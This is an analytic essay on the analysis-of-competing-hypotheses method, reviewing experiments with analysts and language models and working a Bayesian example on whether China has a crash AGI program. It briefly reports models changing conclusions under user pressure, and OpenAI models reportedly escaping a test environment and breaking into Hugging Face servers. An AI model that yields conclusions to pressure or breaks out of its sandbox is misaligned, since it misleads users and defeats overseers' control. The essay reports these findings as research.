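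The recommendation to give every hypothesis an equal prior is meant to stop analysts from hiding a bias in the priors or counting the same evidence twice. Any reason for favoring a hypothesis would then have to appear in the model as evidence. The goal is sensible, but an analyst can achieve it more simply by writing down the reason for each prior and showing the result under several sets of priors.

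Their software also combines the items as if they were independent, so it would not catch the duplicated newspaper report either.

### Experiments with analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most detailed test of ACH, which randomly assigned 50 practicing analysts at a British intelligence organization to two equal groups. One group took a half-day course in ACH and had to use it. The other could use any approach and took the course afterwards.

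The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. Under Bayes' rule, assuming the traits were independent, the correct answer was the Conda tribe, at 46 percent, followed by the Dengo tribe, at 31 percent.

| Result | ACH group | Other group |
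|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Noted all 12 traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the traits were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but not more accurate. They were much less likely to use the population shares, which ACH provides no place to enter. Only five of the 25 followed the instruction to rank the tribes by contradicting evidence alone, and most added up the evidence for and against each tribe.

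The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH does harm. ACH users rated the usefulness of the traits much better. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the ACH users who rated the traits best were no more accurate than the rest.

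Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted figures brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Part of that benefit arises because averaging pulls extreme guesses toward the middle, which makes even random answers less wrong. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers.

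The experiment was small, and its participants had worked as analysts for an average of only 14 months. The task was also much simpler than real intelligence work, because participants were given all four hypotheses and evidence that was not in doubt. Dhami and colleagues saw no reason to expect ACH to do better on harder problems. That may be too pessimistic, because one of ACH's main purposes is to make people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, and the experiment didn't test this.

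### Experiments on confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces this bias in a study of 24 people. They presented the evidence in stages and measured how far people's confidence in an early hypothesis affected their ratings of later evidence. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary, ACH reduced the bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. It did not make people more willing to change hypotheses. Some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it, which would have hidden some of its effect.

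Martha Whitesmith found in a 2019 experiment that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received information.

A larger trial tested whether ACH could stop expert witnesses from favoring the side that hired them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each one, at random, that they were working for the defense, the accuser's side or the court. Half used ACH, and half used the standard German approach. Participants working for the defense emphasized evidence against the accusation more than those working for the accuser did, and ACH did not significantly change this.

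The German approach already requires experts to consider other hypotheses and try to rule them out. The trial therefore suggests that the ACH table adds little for people who already do this. It doesn't show that considering alternatives is useless.

Even the layout of the table may matter. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 people the same kind of information in different formats. Putting the hypotheses in rows reduced confirmation bias, but Heuer's layout, which puts them in columns, did not, and neither did ordinary text. The experiment is worth repeating before changing every manual, but an analyst can easily try the other layout.

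### Language models

Language models can fill in a large table in seconds, so analysts may be tempted to let them run ACH. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 988 cases from fields such as accident investigation and finance, with the experts' conclusions removed, and asked the models to propose hypotheses. In one version, the models could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH.

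The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 360 points apart. Models sometimes narrowed their list of candidates, even though analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to widen it. Zhong and colleagues did not test ACH separately. Another model rated the quality of the hypotheses rather than whether they were true.

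*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) points to weaknesses in the later steps. It describes AI agents that ran experiments to diagnose faults. In 91 percent of sessions, the agents found evidence that could separate the competing causes before they gave a diagnosis, but they were right in only 30 percent of those sessions. An ACH table would have put that evidence in front of them, but a model can fill in a table correctly and then ignore it, as some of the British analysts did.

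The user's opinion can also affect a model's answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared 14 models and found that the most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), planting a hypothesis made two OpenAI models more than 40 points worse on the study's measure of confirmation bias, while three of the four Claude models tested barely changed. An analyst who asks a model to "check whether China has a secret AGI program" may therefore get a different table from one who lists all six hypotheses without hinting at a favorite.

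For now, AI models are probably most useful in the first step. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study that used official American standards for intelligence writing to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. The models' strengths included analysis of alternatives. They struggled to describe the quality of sources and to separate facts from assumptions and judgments, and an analyst has to do both before filling in the table.

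### ACH as a record of reasoning

Defenders of ACH can reply that accuracy on an artificial puzzle is the wrong test. Heuer writes that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer. In his view, ACH leaves an "audit trail" of the evidence and how the analyst interpreted it, so people who disagree can find the exact cell in dispute. ACH also forces analysts to spend time on explanations they would otherwise have dismissed, and often leaves them less sure of the one they favor.

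These benefits are plausible, and researchers have tested parts of them. In the tribe experiment, ACH users noted more of the evidence and were much more likely to test their conclusions. But only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. Those nine tables would have misled readers about how the users reached their conclusions, which makes the tables much less useful as records.

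There is little evidence on teamwork. In a 2008 study by Convertino and colleagues, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, and confirmation bias persisted in all of them. It was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs, which supports Heuer's advice to bring in people who think differently. But every group used ACH, so the study can't show whether ACH helped.

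In another small study, Murukannaiah and colleagues had 20 students use either ACH or a version that also asked for the premises behind each conclusion and for critical questions about them. Students using the second version stated more of their assumptions, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. This suggests that a table of marks is a poor record without the reasons behind them.

None of these experiments tested whether a reviewer finds mistakes faster with an ACH table than with a well-written report, or whether ACH helps analysts think of a correct hypothesis they would have missed. Those are the main benefits its defenders claim, so the case for ACH as a record still rests mostly on common sense, which is reason enough to keep a table but not to trust the count at the bottom.

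### The version to use for a crash AGI program

An analyst judging whether a country has a crash AGI program should keep Heuer's table and his search for alternatives, but replace the counting with probabilities:

1. **Write specific hypotheses.** Each of the six needs a date and something that it makes unlikely. If the evidence turns out to be improbable under all of them, the correct explanation is probably missing.
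2. **State the priors.** The analyst gives each hypothesis a starting probability and a reason, before scoring any evidence.
3. **Group the evidence.** Reports from one source go in one group, as do signs with one ordinary cause. Expected signs that have not appeared go in too, if someone has looked for them properly.
4. **Enter probabilities.** For each group, the analyst estimates how likely the evidence would be under every hypothesis and writes a sentence explaining the figure. Groups that are about equally likely under all six go on a separate list.
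5. **Work separately, then average.** Two or three analysts fill in the table without seeing each other's figures. They apply Bayes' rule, check that each person's results add up to 100 percent, and average them. Large disagreements are worth discussing before anyone relies on the average.
6. **Change the inputs.** The analysts recalculate with different priors and without the most influential items, and report the range of results.
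7. **Explain any departure.** If the final judgment differs from the calculation, the analysts write down why and add the missing reason to the table.

No experiment has tested this combination. Its best-supported parts are making the probabilities add up and averaging them across several people. Some of the support comes from the tribe experiment. Karvetski and colleagues also found in 2013 that making people's probabilities consistent improved accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Combining the probabilities, with more weight for the more consistent people, improved it further. The case for the other parts rests on the ways counting fails. This version takes more work than marking pluses and minuses, but most of the signs on a typical list belong in a few groups, so the final table can be short.

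## Working through the evidence on China

Before scoring the evidence on China, an analyst has to specify the period the hypotheses cover. Here, the question is which of the six best describes the central government's approach to AI in the second half of 2026. China probably fits more than one, so each hypothesis stands for the goal the government would put first if two goals needed the same chips.

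The starting probabilities come from the earlier example. A secret crash program (A) gets 3 percent and open national mobilization (B) gets 2 percent, because governments rarely start a crash program for any technology. Industrial policy to spread AI (C) gets 40 percent because that is how China has treated its other favored sectors. Companies pursuing AGI with ordinary state support (D) get 35 percent because Chinese companies were already competing hard to build leading models. Hedging (E) gets 15 percent because it is cheap and hard to see. A program for show (F) gets 5 percent because governments usually want their spending to do more than impress people.

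### Two readings of Chinese policy

Matthew Johnson argues in a paper for the Jamestown Foundation that AGI is a goal of the Chinese state. He says the Communist Party pursues both frontier research and the spread of AI under a "new national system" (新型举国体制, also translated as "new whole-nation system"), in which the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. As evidence, he cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the Beijing city government and two ministries have supported since 2020, and a Shanghai notice from April 2025 that divided AGI research into five branches, including robots and brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues at CSET reached a similar conclusion from their work on Wuhan and on robots.

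Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee the opposite in April 2026: "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (Chan 2026). He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will improve factories, hospitals and government services. He said Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and capital. The Brookings commentary on China's "multiple AI races" makes the same three-part argument, so an analyst should count the two as one source.

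Johnson and Chan disagree about whether China's leaders want AGI, but much less about whether China has a crash program. Johnson writes that the pursuit of AGI is "not a quixotic moonshot" and describes a patient effort that pays for itself by improving industry. A state could follow that strategy for decades without sacrificing anything.

None of the six hypotheses matches Johnson's view exactly, but C comes closest if AGI is added as a distant goal. An analyst can split C into two versions, one in which officials want only growth and another in which they also want AGI eventually. The new five-year plan helps to distinguish them because it mentions AGI. Suppose officials would mention AGI in such a plan 80 percent of the time if they wanted it and 40 percent if they didn't. If the two versions start out equally likely, the mention makes the second twice as likely as the first.

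The 40 percent estimate accounts for the possibility that scientists got their preferred terms into official documents. Zilan Qian, writing for ChinaTalk, found that the plan's wording closely follows how leading Chinese scientists had already described the route to AGI. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session on AI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close and will change everything.

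So Johnson is probably right that AGI is one of the state's goals, and Chan's flat denial is hard to reconcile with a plan published a month before he testified. But officials' willingness to "explore" AGI is a much weaker commitment than a willingness to make sacrifices for it.

An anonymous debate that ChinaTalk published in early 2025 addresses the question of a crash program more directly, because its "Skeptic" looked at what officials did after the Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023. The industry ministry included the term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were supposed to build data centers with 1,024 chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

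The Believer replied that the Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years. The Skeptic calculated that this was about $28 billion a year, spread across chips, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. The debate's author judged that the Skeptic had the better case, but said that radical centralization of resources and a change of tone could together change that verdict.

### The filled-in table

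Each figure in the table is a judgment about the chance of seeing the item if the hypothesis were true. The reasons for these judgments follow.

| Date | Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National AI plan lists general AI as a research topic | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| April 2025 | Xi tells the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI | 80% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
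| August 2025 | "AI+" plan sets targets for adoption | 85% | 80% | 95% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Early 2026 | Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's H200 chips | 25% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan tells officials to "explore" AGI | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | Chinese companies spend far less than American ones | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Summer 2026 | Leading companies publish their models' weights | 40% | 40% | 85% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
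| July–September 2026 | Laboratory leaders talk of AGI and self-improving AI | 80% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls exempt open-source AI | 50% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| November 2026 | House committees describe state support for AI companies | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| November 2026 | Party journal warns of an "intelligence explosion" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
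| To December 2026 | No known order moving chips to one AGI project | 70% | 25% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In seven of the 12 rows, the highest figure is less than 1.2 times the lowest. Those rows include most of the evidence people cite in arguments about Chinese intentions.

### Items that both sides quote

Johnson's paper and Chan's testimony both cite the 2017 plan and the "AI+" plan. Johnson treats the first as the origin of China's AGI goal and the second as the point when AGI became part of national planning. Chan cites them to show that Beijing wants to put AI into manufacturing, health care and education. Each plan easily fits both readings, so neither can settle the dispute.

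The 2017 plan refers to general AI in one item on a list of research topics, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Johnson quotes this phrase, which contains the usual Chinese term for AGI, but later writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Whatever the drafters meant, a research topic listed nine years ago is not evidence of what the state is doing now, so all six figures stay the same.

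Xi's instruction in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI could apply to any technology his government favors. It is slightly more likely under open mobilization or a program for show, because both depend on public exhortation. The "AI+" targets are a little more likely under C, since its whole purpose is to spread AI, but a government with a crash program would also want productive factories.

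Johnson's "new national system" is no more distinctive. Yang Jianlei lists the same system among China's advantages in *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?* (2026), from a Party journal, because it can concentrate effort and prevent wasteful duplication. Yang also calls AI a new kind of "production tool", which is much closer to Chan's view than to Johnson's.

Skeptics also rely on weak evidence when they cite official reassurances. *China's Three Paths to Leading Global AI Governance* (Chen Zhimin, 2026) quotes Xi as saying in July that AI development should not be a "solo" by one country. A government that was secretly racing to build AGI would probably say the same, so the remark deserves no more weight than Iraq's denials about its aluminum tubes.

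### The spending gap

Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan contrasts this with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. ChinaTalk's Skeptic had made a similar comparison earlier and concluded that China had nowhere near the "AGI fever" of the United States.

Although the spending gap is good evidence of how fast China can progress, it is poor evidence of what its government is trying to do. Chinese companies have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips, so they would spend less than American companies whatever Beijing wanted. Even a crash program wouldn't close the gap. A program that took 0.4 percent of China's GDP, the same share the Manhattan Project took of America's, would cost roughly $72 billion a year, or about a tenth of what the four American companies expected to spend by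 October. An analyst waiting for Chinese spending to match American spending could therefore miss a crash program of that size.

### What the laboratories say

Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), talks about AGI more openly than almost anyone in China. In July 2026 he told employees about a "Touch High" plan for AGI research, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Levi Li, 2026) reports that he has also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, a critical path to AGI.

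In September Tang announced a first result. Yicai's *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie* (2026) reports that an agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model did most of the work of adapting a smaller model to Chinese chips. The team finished within two weeks and raised the system's throughput 3.2 times. Tang said full self-improvement was still far off, but that a small loop had started in which the model improves the system that runs it.

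Other researchers are just as open. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a report titled "The Last AI Built by Humans", by people from leading universities and technology companies. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

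This talk is most likely under D, because companies that want AGI and investors' money have strong reasons to announce their progress, but it is only slightly less likely under the other hypotheses. It also shows that these researchers haven't disappeared from public view, though a secret program could recruit people foreigners have never heard of.

Silence about self-improvement would be no more informative. The ChinaTalk article describes a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai whose AI system found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. The laboratory presented the work as part of "AI+" and never used the term "recursive self-improvement". The company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, also without using the term. Automating programming is worthwhile whether or not a company believes in AGI, so Qian warns against judging China's determination by how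 often its officials and companies use either term.

### State support and the House investigation

In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China reported that leading Chinese developers were losing a great deal of money and surviving with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Chinese state support for AI is therefore well documented, but all six hypotheses predict it. D and F get slightly lower figures because they require less state support.

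The committees explained the support as an attempt to win customers and make them dependent on Chinese technology. They noted that China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that some Chinese licenses now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Selling cheaply to gain market share and charging more later is a familiar business strategy. The chairmen even described the United States as racing to build "Super Intelligence" while Beijing copies American models to close the gap.

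The chairmen didn't mention a Chinese crash program in their foreword, although they wanted to alarm Congress. As with the USCC's 2024 report, the omission is only slight evidence against A, because the committees also wrote a classified annex.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

On November 16, 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called Qing Yuan's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative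 outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

The sentence could suggest that Chinese leaders have begun to take very powerful AI seriously, in which case they might race to build it or try to slow everyone down. Qing Yuan argues for neither in the article, which is about international governance. *Qiushi*'s summary of its recommendations combines safety red lines and human control with "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

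There were also ordinary reasons for the article to appear when it did. Trump and Xi met three days later, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Qiushi*'s website had already published a similar warning in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?* (2026) used that incident to criticize America's light regulation.

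Other official outlets published different messages that month. Fan Yaolin, who works at a research center under the industry ministry, argued in Guangming Daily that society needs AGI only if people can observe, trace and restrain what it does (*What Kind of AGI Do We Need?*, 2026). Fan rejected building AGI first and adding safeguards later. Ten days after the *Qiushi* article, *The intelligent economy* (2026) in People's Daily presented AI as a new engine for China's development.

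A warning like Qing Yuan's is unusual under any hypothesis, so every figure in its row is only 20 percent. If more senior officials repeat the warning, the assumption that leaders think AGI is near will become easier to defend, and analysts should raise the starting probabilities of both a race and an attempt at restraint.

### What American intelligence agencies say

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030". Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, presented this as the intelligence agencies' assessment, not her personal view. The Senate version, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), contains the same judgment, and neither statement mentions AGI.

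A country could lead the world in AI by having the most capable models, the most users or the most productive factories. The judgment therefore fits A, B, C and D about equally well. It fits E less well, since a hedging state isn't yet trying to win. It fits F only if the agencies have been fooled.

It also contains little new. The agencies said the same thing a year earlier, according to a Reuters story published by Nukta, and the Chinese government announced its 2030 goal in 2017. The judgment isn't in the table because the agencies drew it from evidence, some of which the table already includes. Someone who counted the 2017 plan and both assessments as three signs could be counting one Chinese document three times.

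### The items that separate the hypotheses

After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. This is the most informative thing the Chinese government is known to have done, because it chose to give up some AI progress to help Chinese chipmakers. Chinese AI companies badly need better chips, and more H200s would have helped them train stronger models sooner.

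A government that valued early AGI above almost everything else would probably have taken the chips. It might still have refused them if it feared hidden flaws or another American cutoff, or quietly exempted its own project, so A gets 25 percent rather than a figure near zero. Refusing the chips is much easier to explain under C, where self-reliance is a goal, and under E, since a hedging state would want a secure supply for later. D gets 40 percent because the government overrode what its AI companies presumably wanted.

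The five-year plan published in March 2026 is evidence against the public hypotheses. It includes an instruction to "explore" AGI in the same sentence as robots, AI agents and several other research topics. That sentence contains no deadline, budget or lead agency, and ChinaTalk notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Open mobilization should have produced much firmer wording, and so should a program meant to impress people. Mild wording is about equally likely under A, C, D and E.

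The plan also moves some decisions away from the state. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, notes in the DigiChina collection that it gives leading companies "greater autonomy" to choose technical routes and partners on state-funded projects. A government could give contractors a lot of freedom in a crash program, as the United States did with Apollo, but it would still set the goal. Murphy sees the change as an attempt to get more commercial products out of Chinese research.

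Chinese companies have also kept publishing very strong models. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) lists three from 2026 whose weights anyone can download: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American AI developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

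A state that saw frontier AI as a decisive advantage would have had a strong reason to block the release of Zhipu's model. But a secret program could still exist at a separate institute, and continued releases might help hide it, so A still gets 40 percent. C gets 85 percent because free models help AI spread. D gets less, 70 percent, because companies sometimes do better by keeping their best models private.

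The calculation below leaves out the open-source exemption in the draft export controls of October 2026. The exemption supports the same conclusion as the releases, but both follow from China's support for open-source AI, so it adds very little once an analyst knows about the releases.

The last row records that no public order has moved chips from paying customers to a single AGI project. Neither Johnson nor Chan describes a secret order. In the earlier example, such a transfer had a 50 percent chance of happening under A and a 75 percent chance under B. If outsiders would notice a secret transfer under A 60 percent of the time and an open one under B every time, the chance that they see no transfer is 70 percent under A and 25 percent under B.

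### Whether any strong sign is visible

None of the five possible strong signs described earlier is publicly visible in China. The order is missing, and there are no good reports of companies turning away profitable customers for a year, of a finished model that nobody is allowed to use, or of cuts to another national priority to pay for AGI. Companies are also still publishing their models. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, but a restriction could have commercial or security reasons, and considering one requires no sacrifice.

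China's closest thing to a crash program is in semiconductors. Chan calls its effort to build its own chip supply chain "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that China can't buy abroad. Chinese factories also make advanced chips with older machines, which wastes more chips and raises the cost of each one. The new five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" in this field.

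China's chip drive comes close to passing the test of cost, because China pays far more for its own chips than for imported ones. But China says its aim is independence from the United States, and the import limits suggest that it is sincere. The drive also shows that foreigners can learn a good deal about a Chinese crash effort. If they can find a prototype machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, they would have some chance of finding a giant AGI project.

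The chips would still be useful for AGI later, so the drive fits hedging as well as industrial policy. Another part of the five-year plan also fits both. Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina collection that officials intend to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. The plan also promotes leasing computing power and reducing its cost for small and medium-sized companies, which suggests the government expects many customers.

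The Paper's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reports that Zhipu's agent did its work on a cluster of 100,000 chips. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic had said that nobody in China was building one that large. This is a large change in 18 months, but it isn't the concentration that a crash program would require. By Chan's figures, 100,000 chips is 8 percent of the roughly 1.25 million AI chips that Huawei and Cambricon alone planned to produce in 2026. Zhipu was also using its agent to run a commercial model more cheaply, which is what a company with customers would do.

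### The result and one reversed assumption

The calculation uses the four rows that separate the hypotheses and don't repeat each other: the import limits, the wording of the five-year plan, the open models and the missing order. Under Bayes' rule, C's starting probability is multiplied by its four figures, 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.85 × 0.98, which gives about 0.100. Dividing that by 0.176, the total for all six hypotheses, gives C a probability of 57 percent.

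The result for A depends heavily on the assumption that a secret program would need China's leading companies and their chips. The last column instead assumes that the state has a separate project that outsiders never notice, with its own staff and chips. Companies would then keep publishing, the import limits wouldn't affect the project and no order would come to light, so A gets the same figures as C in all four rows.

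| Hypothesis | Starting probability | After the evidence | With the assumption reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Secret state crash program | 3% | 0.6% | 4% |
| B. Open national mobilization | 2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| C. Industrial policy to spread AI | 40% | 57% | 55% |
| D. Companies pursuing AGI | 35% | 27% | 26% |
| E. Hedging | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| F. Program for show or deception | 5% | 1% | 1% |

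Industrial policy is the most likely explanation, about twice as likely as companies pursuing AGI and four times as likely as hedging. The combined probability of the two kinds of crash program falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. Reversing the assumption brings it back to 4 percent, because an analyst can learn almost nothing about a perfectly hidden program.

The reversed assumption isn't absurd. A tenth of the chips that Huawei and Cambricon planned to make in 2026 would fill a cluster larger than the one Zhipu used, and foreign estimates of Chinese production may not be accurate enough to show that those chips were missing. The project would also need researchers as good as those at the leading companies, and recruiting them without attracting attention may be harder than diverting the chips.

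Readers who start with a higher probability of a crash program will end with a higher one. If the two crash programs, A and B, start at 12 and 8 percent, with the other four reduced in proportion, they end up at 3 percent together, or 17 percent with the assumption reversed. Even then, industrial policy and companies pursuing AGI are each more likely than a crash program.

Industrial policy's lead (C) over companies pursuing AGI (D) is less secure. It depends largely on the row for import limits, which is based on a single sentence in the Brookings commentary. Without that row, C falls to 49 percent and D rises to 36 percent. If the analyst also swaps the starting probabilities of C and D, the two are almost even. The crash programs stay at about 1 percent in both cases. The evidence therefore distinguishes a crash program from ordinary activity much better than it shows whether the government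 or the companies are setting the direction.

All these figures come from one set of judgments, but the procedure described earlier calls for two or three analysts working separately. Another analyst might reasonably give A 60 percent for the open models instead of 40, which would raise A's final probability from 0.6 to 0.9 percent.

Qian's research raises a different problem, because the rows that separate the hypotheses mostly concern chips and language models. Many Chinese scientists think AI will need to learn from the physical world to reach human level. Qian expects that Beijing, if it decided to race, would not rush to build the kind of software American laboratories have in mind. A crash program might then take robots and engineers from factories and leave the language-model companies alone. The table would miss such a program unless the last row also covered orders that moved robots,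 test sites or production lines away from the businesses using them.

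## Choosing what to look for next and stating how sure one is

Given the public evidence on China, the probability of a crash program is about 0.6 percent, or about 4 percent if the state has a separate project that outsiders never notice. More evidence could narrow that range, but analysts have limited time and tend to collect whatever is easy to find, such as published budgets. They would do better to rank possible observations by how much each could change their judgment.

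Before collecting anything, the analyst works out what the probability of a crash program would be after each possible result. Suppose that probability is now 5 percent and the analyst already knows that AI spending has jumped. The analyst could get a more detailed estimate of the budget or check whether 200 leading researchers still publish and travel. In this invented example, the budget estimate shows another large rise 90 percent of the time if there is a crash program and 85 percent of the time if there isn't. The check on researchers finds a whole team missing 50 percent of the time if there is a program and 5 percent of the time if there isn't.

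| Observation | Result | Chance of this result | Probability of a crash program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| More budget data | Another large rise | 85% | 5.3% |
| | No large rise | 15% | 3.4% |
| Check on researchers | A team is missing | 7% | 34% |
| | Everyone is accounted for | 93% | 2.7% |

The check on researchers will probably find nothing unusual, which may be why people neglect such checks. But an official who would act at a probability of 10 percent would make the same decision after either budget result, so the budget data is worthless to that official even if it's free. In decision theory, the value of information is the average amount by which an observation improves a decision. The cost of collecting the information matters only once the analyst knows that some result could change a decision.

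### What silence is worth

When a search finds nothing, how much that means depends on how likely the search was to find a real program. Let *p* be the probability of a program before the search, *d* the chance that the search would notice a real one, and *f* the chance of a false sign when there is none. The probability after finding nothing is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

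The table starts at 5 percent and assumes a false sign 5 percent of the time.

| Chance of noticing a real program | Probability after silence | Probability after a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |

The last row is roughly the standard for nuclear inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's target as about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors have a legal right of access to the sites they inspect, but no foreigner has that right for Chinese data centers.

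To detect a crash program, analysts have to both find the site and recognize what it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A crash program on one site would be much larger. But if satellites would find the site 95 percent of the time and analysts would recognize its purpose 20 percent of the time, the chance of noticing the program is only 19 percent. If analysts noticed nothing, the probability that a program exists would then fall from 5 percent to 4.3 percent.

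Gaps in public records are a poor sign of concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into.

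A second year in which the search finds nothing is weaker evidence than the first. A program that escaped the first search because it was underground will probably escape the same search again. Treating the years as independent, with a 60 percent chance of detection in each, would therefore give too low a probability that a program exists, 0.9 percent. To learn much more, the analyst has to search in a different way.

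### Which observations separate a state program from a company's

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce a future ban on dangerous AI research. Eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organizations that have declared themselves, five would check what known chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models or methods from spreading. One of the violators Scher considers is "a secret Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

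Most of the 28 mechanisms require an agreement that China has not signed. Many would also show what a project is doing but not who wants it done. The table rates some of them only for how well they would distinguish a state program from a company's. These ratings are judgments and are not part of the catalog.

| Mechanism | Usable without China's consent? | Separates a state program from a company's? |
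|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they can get word out | Well, if they know who gave the orders |
| Intelligence gathering on known researchers and companies | Partly | Well, if it traces who pays for chips and staff |
| Intelligence gathering to find unknown projects | Partly | Poorly, until someone identifies the sponsor |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Only with people who travel or emigrate | Moderately |
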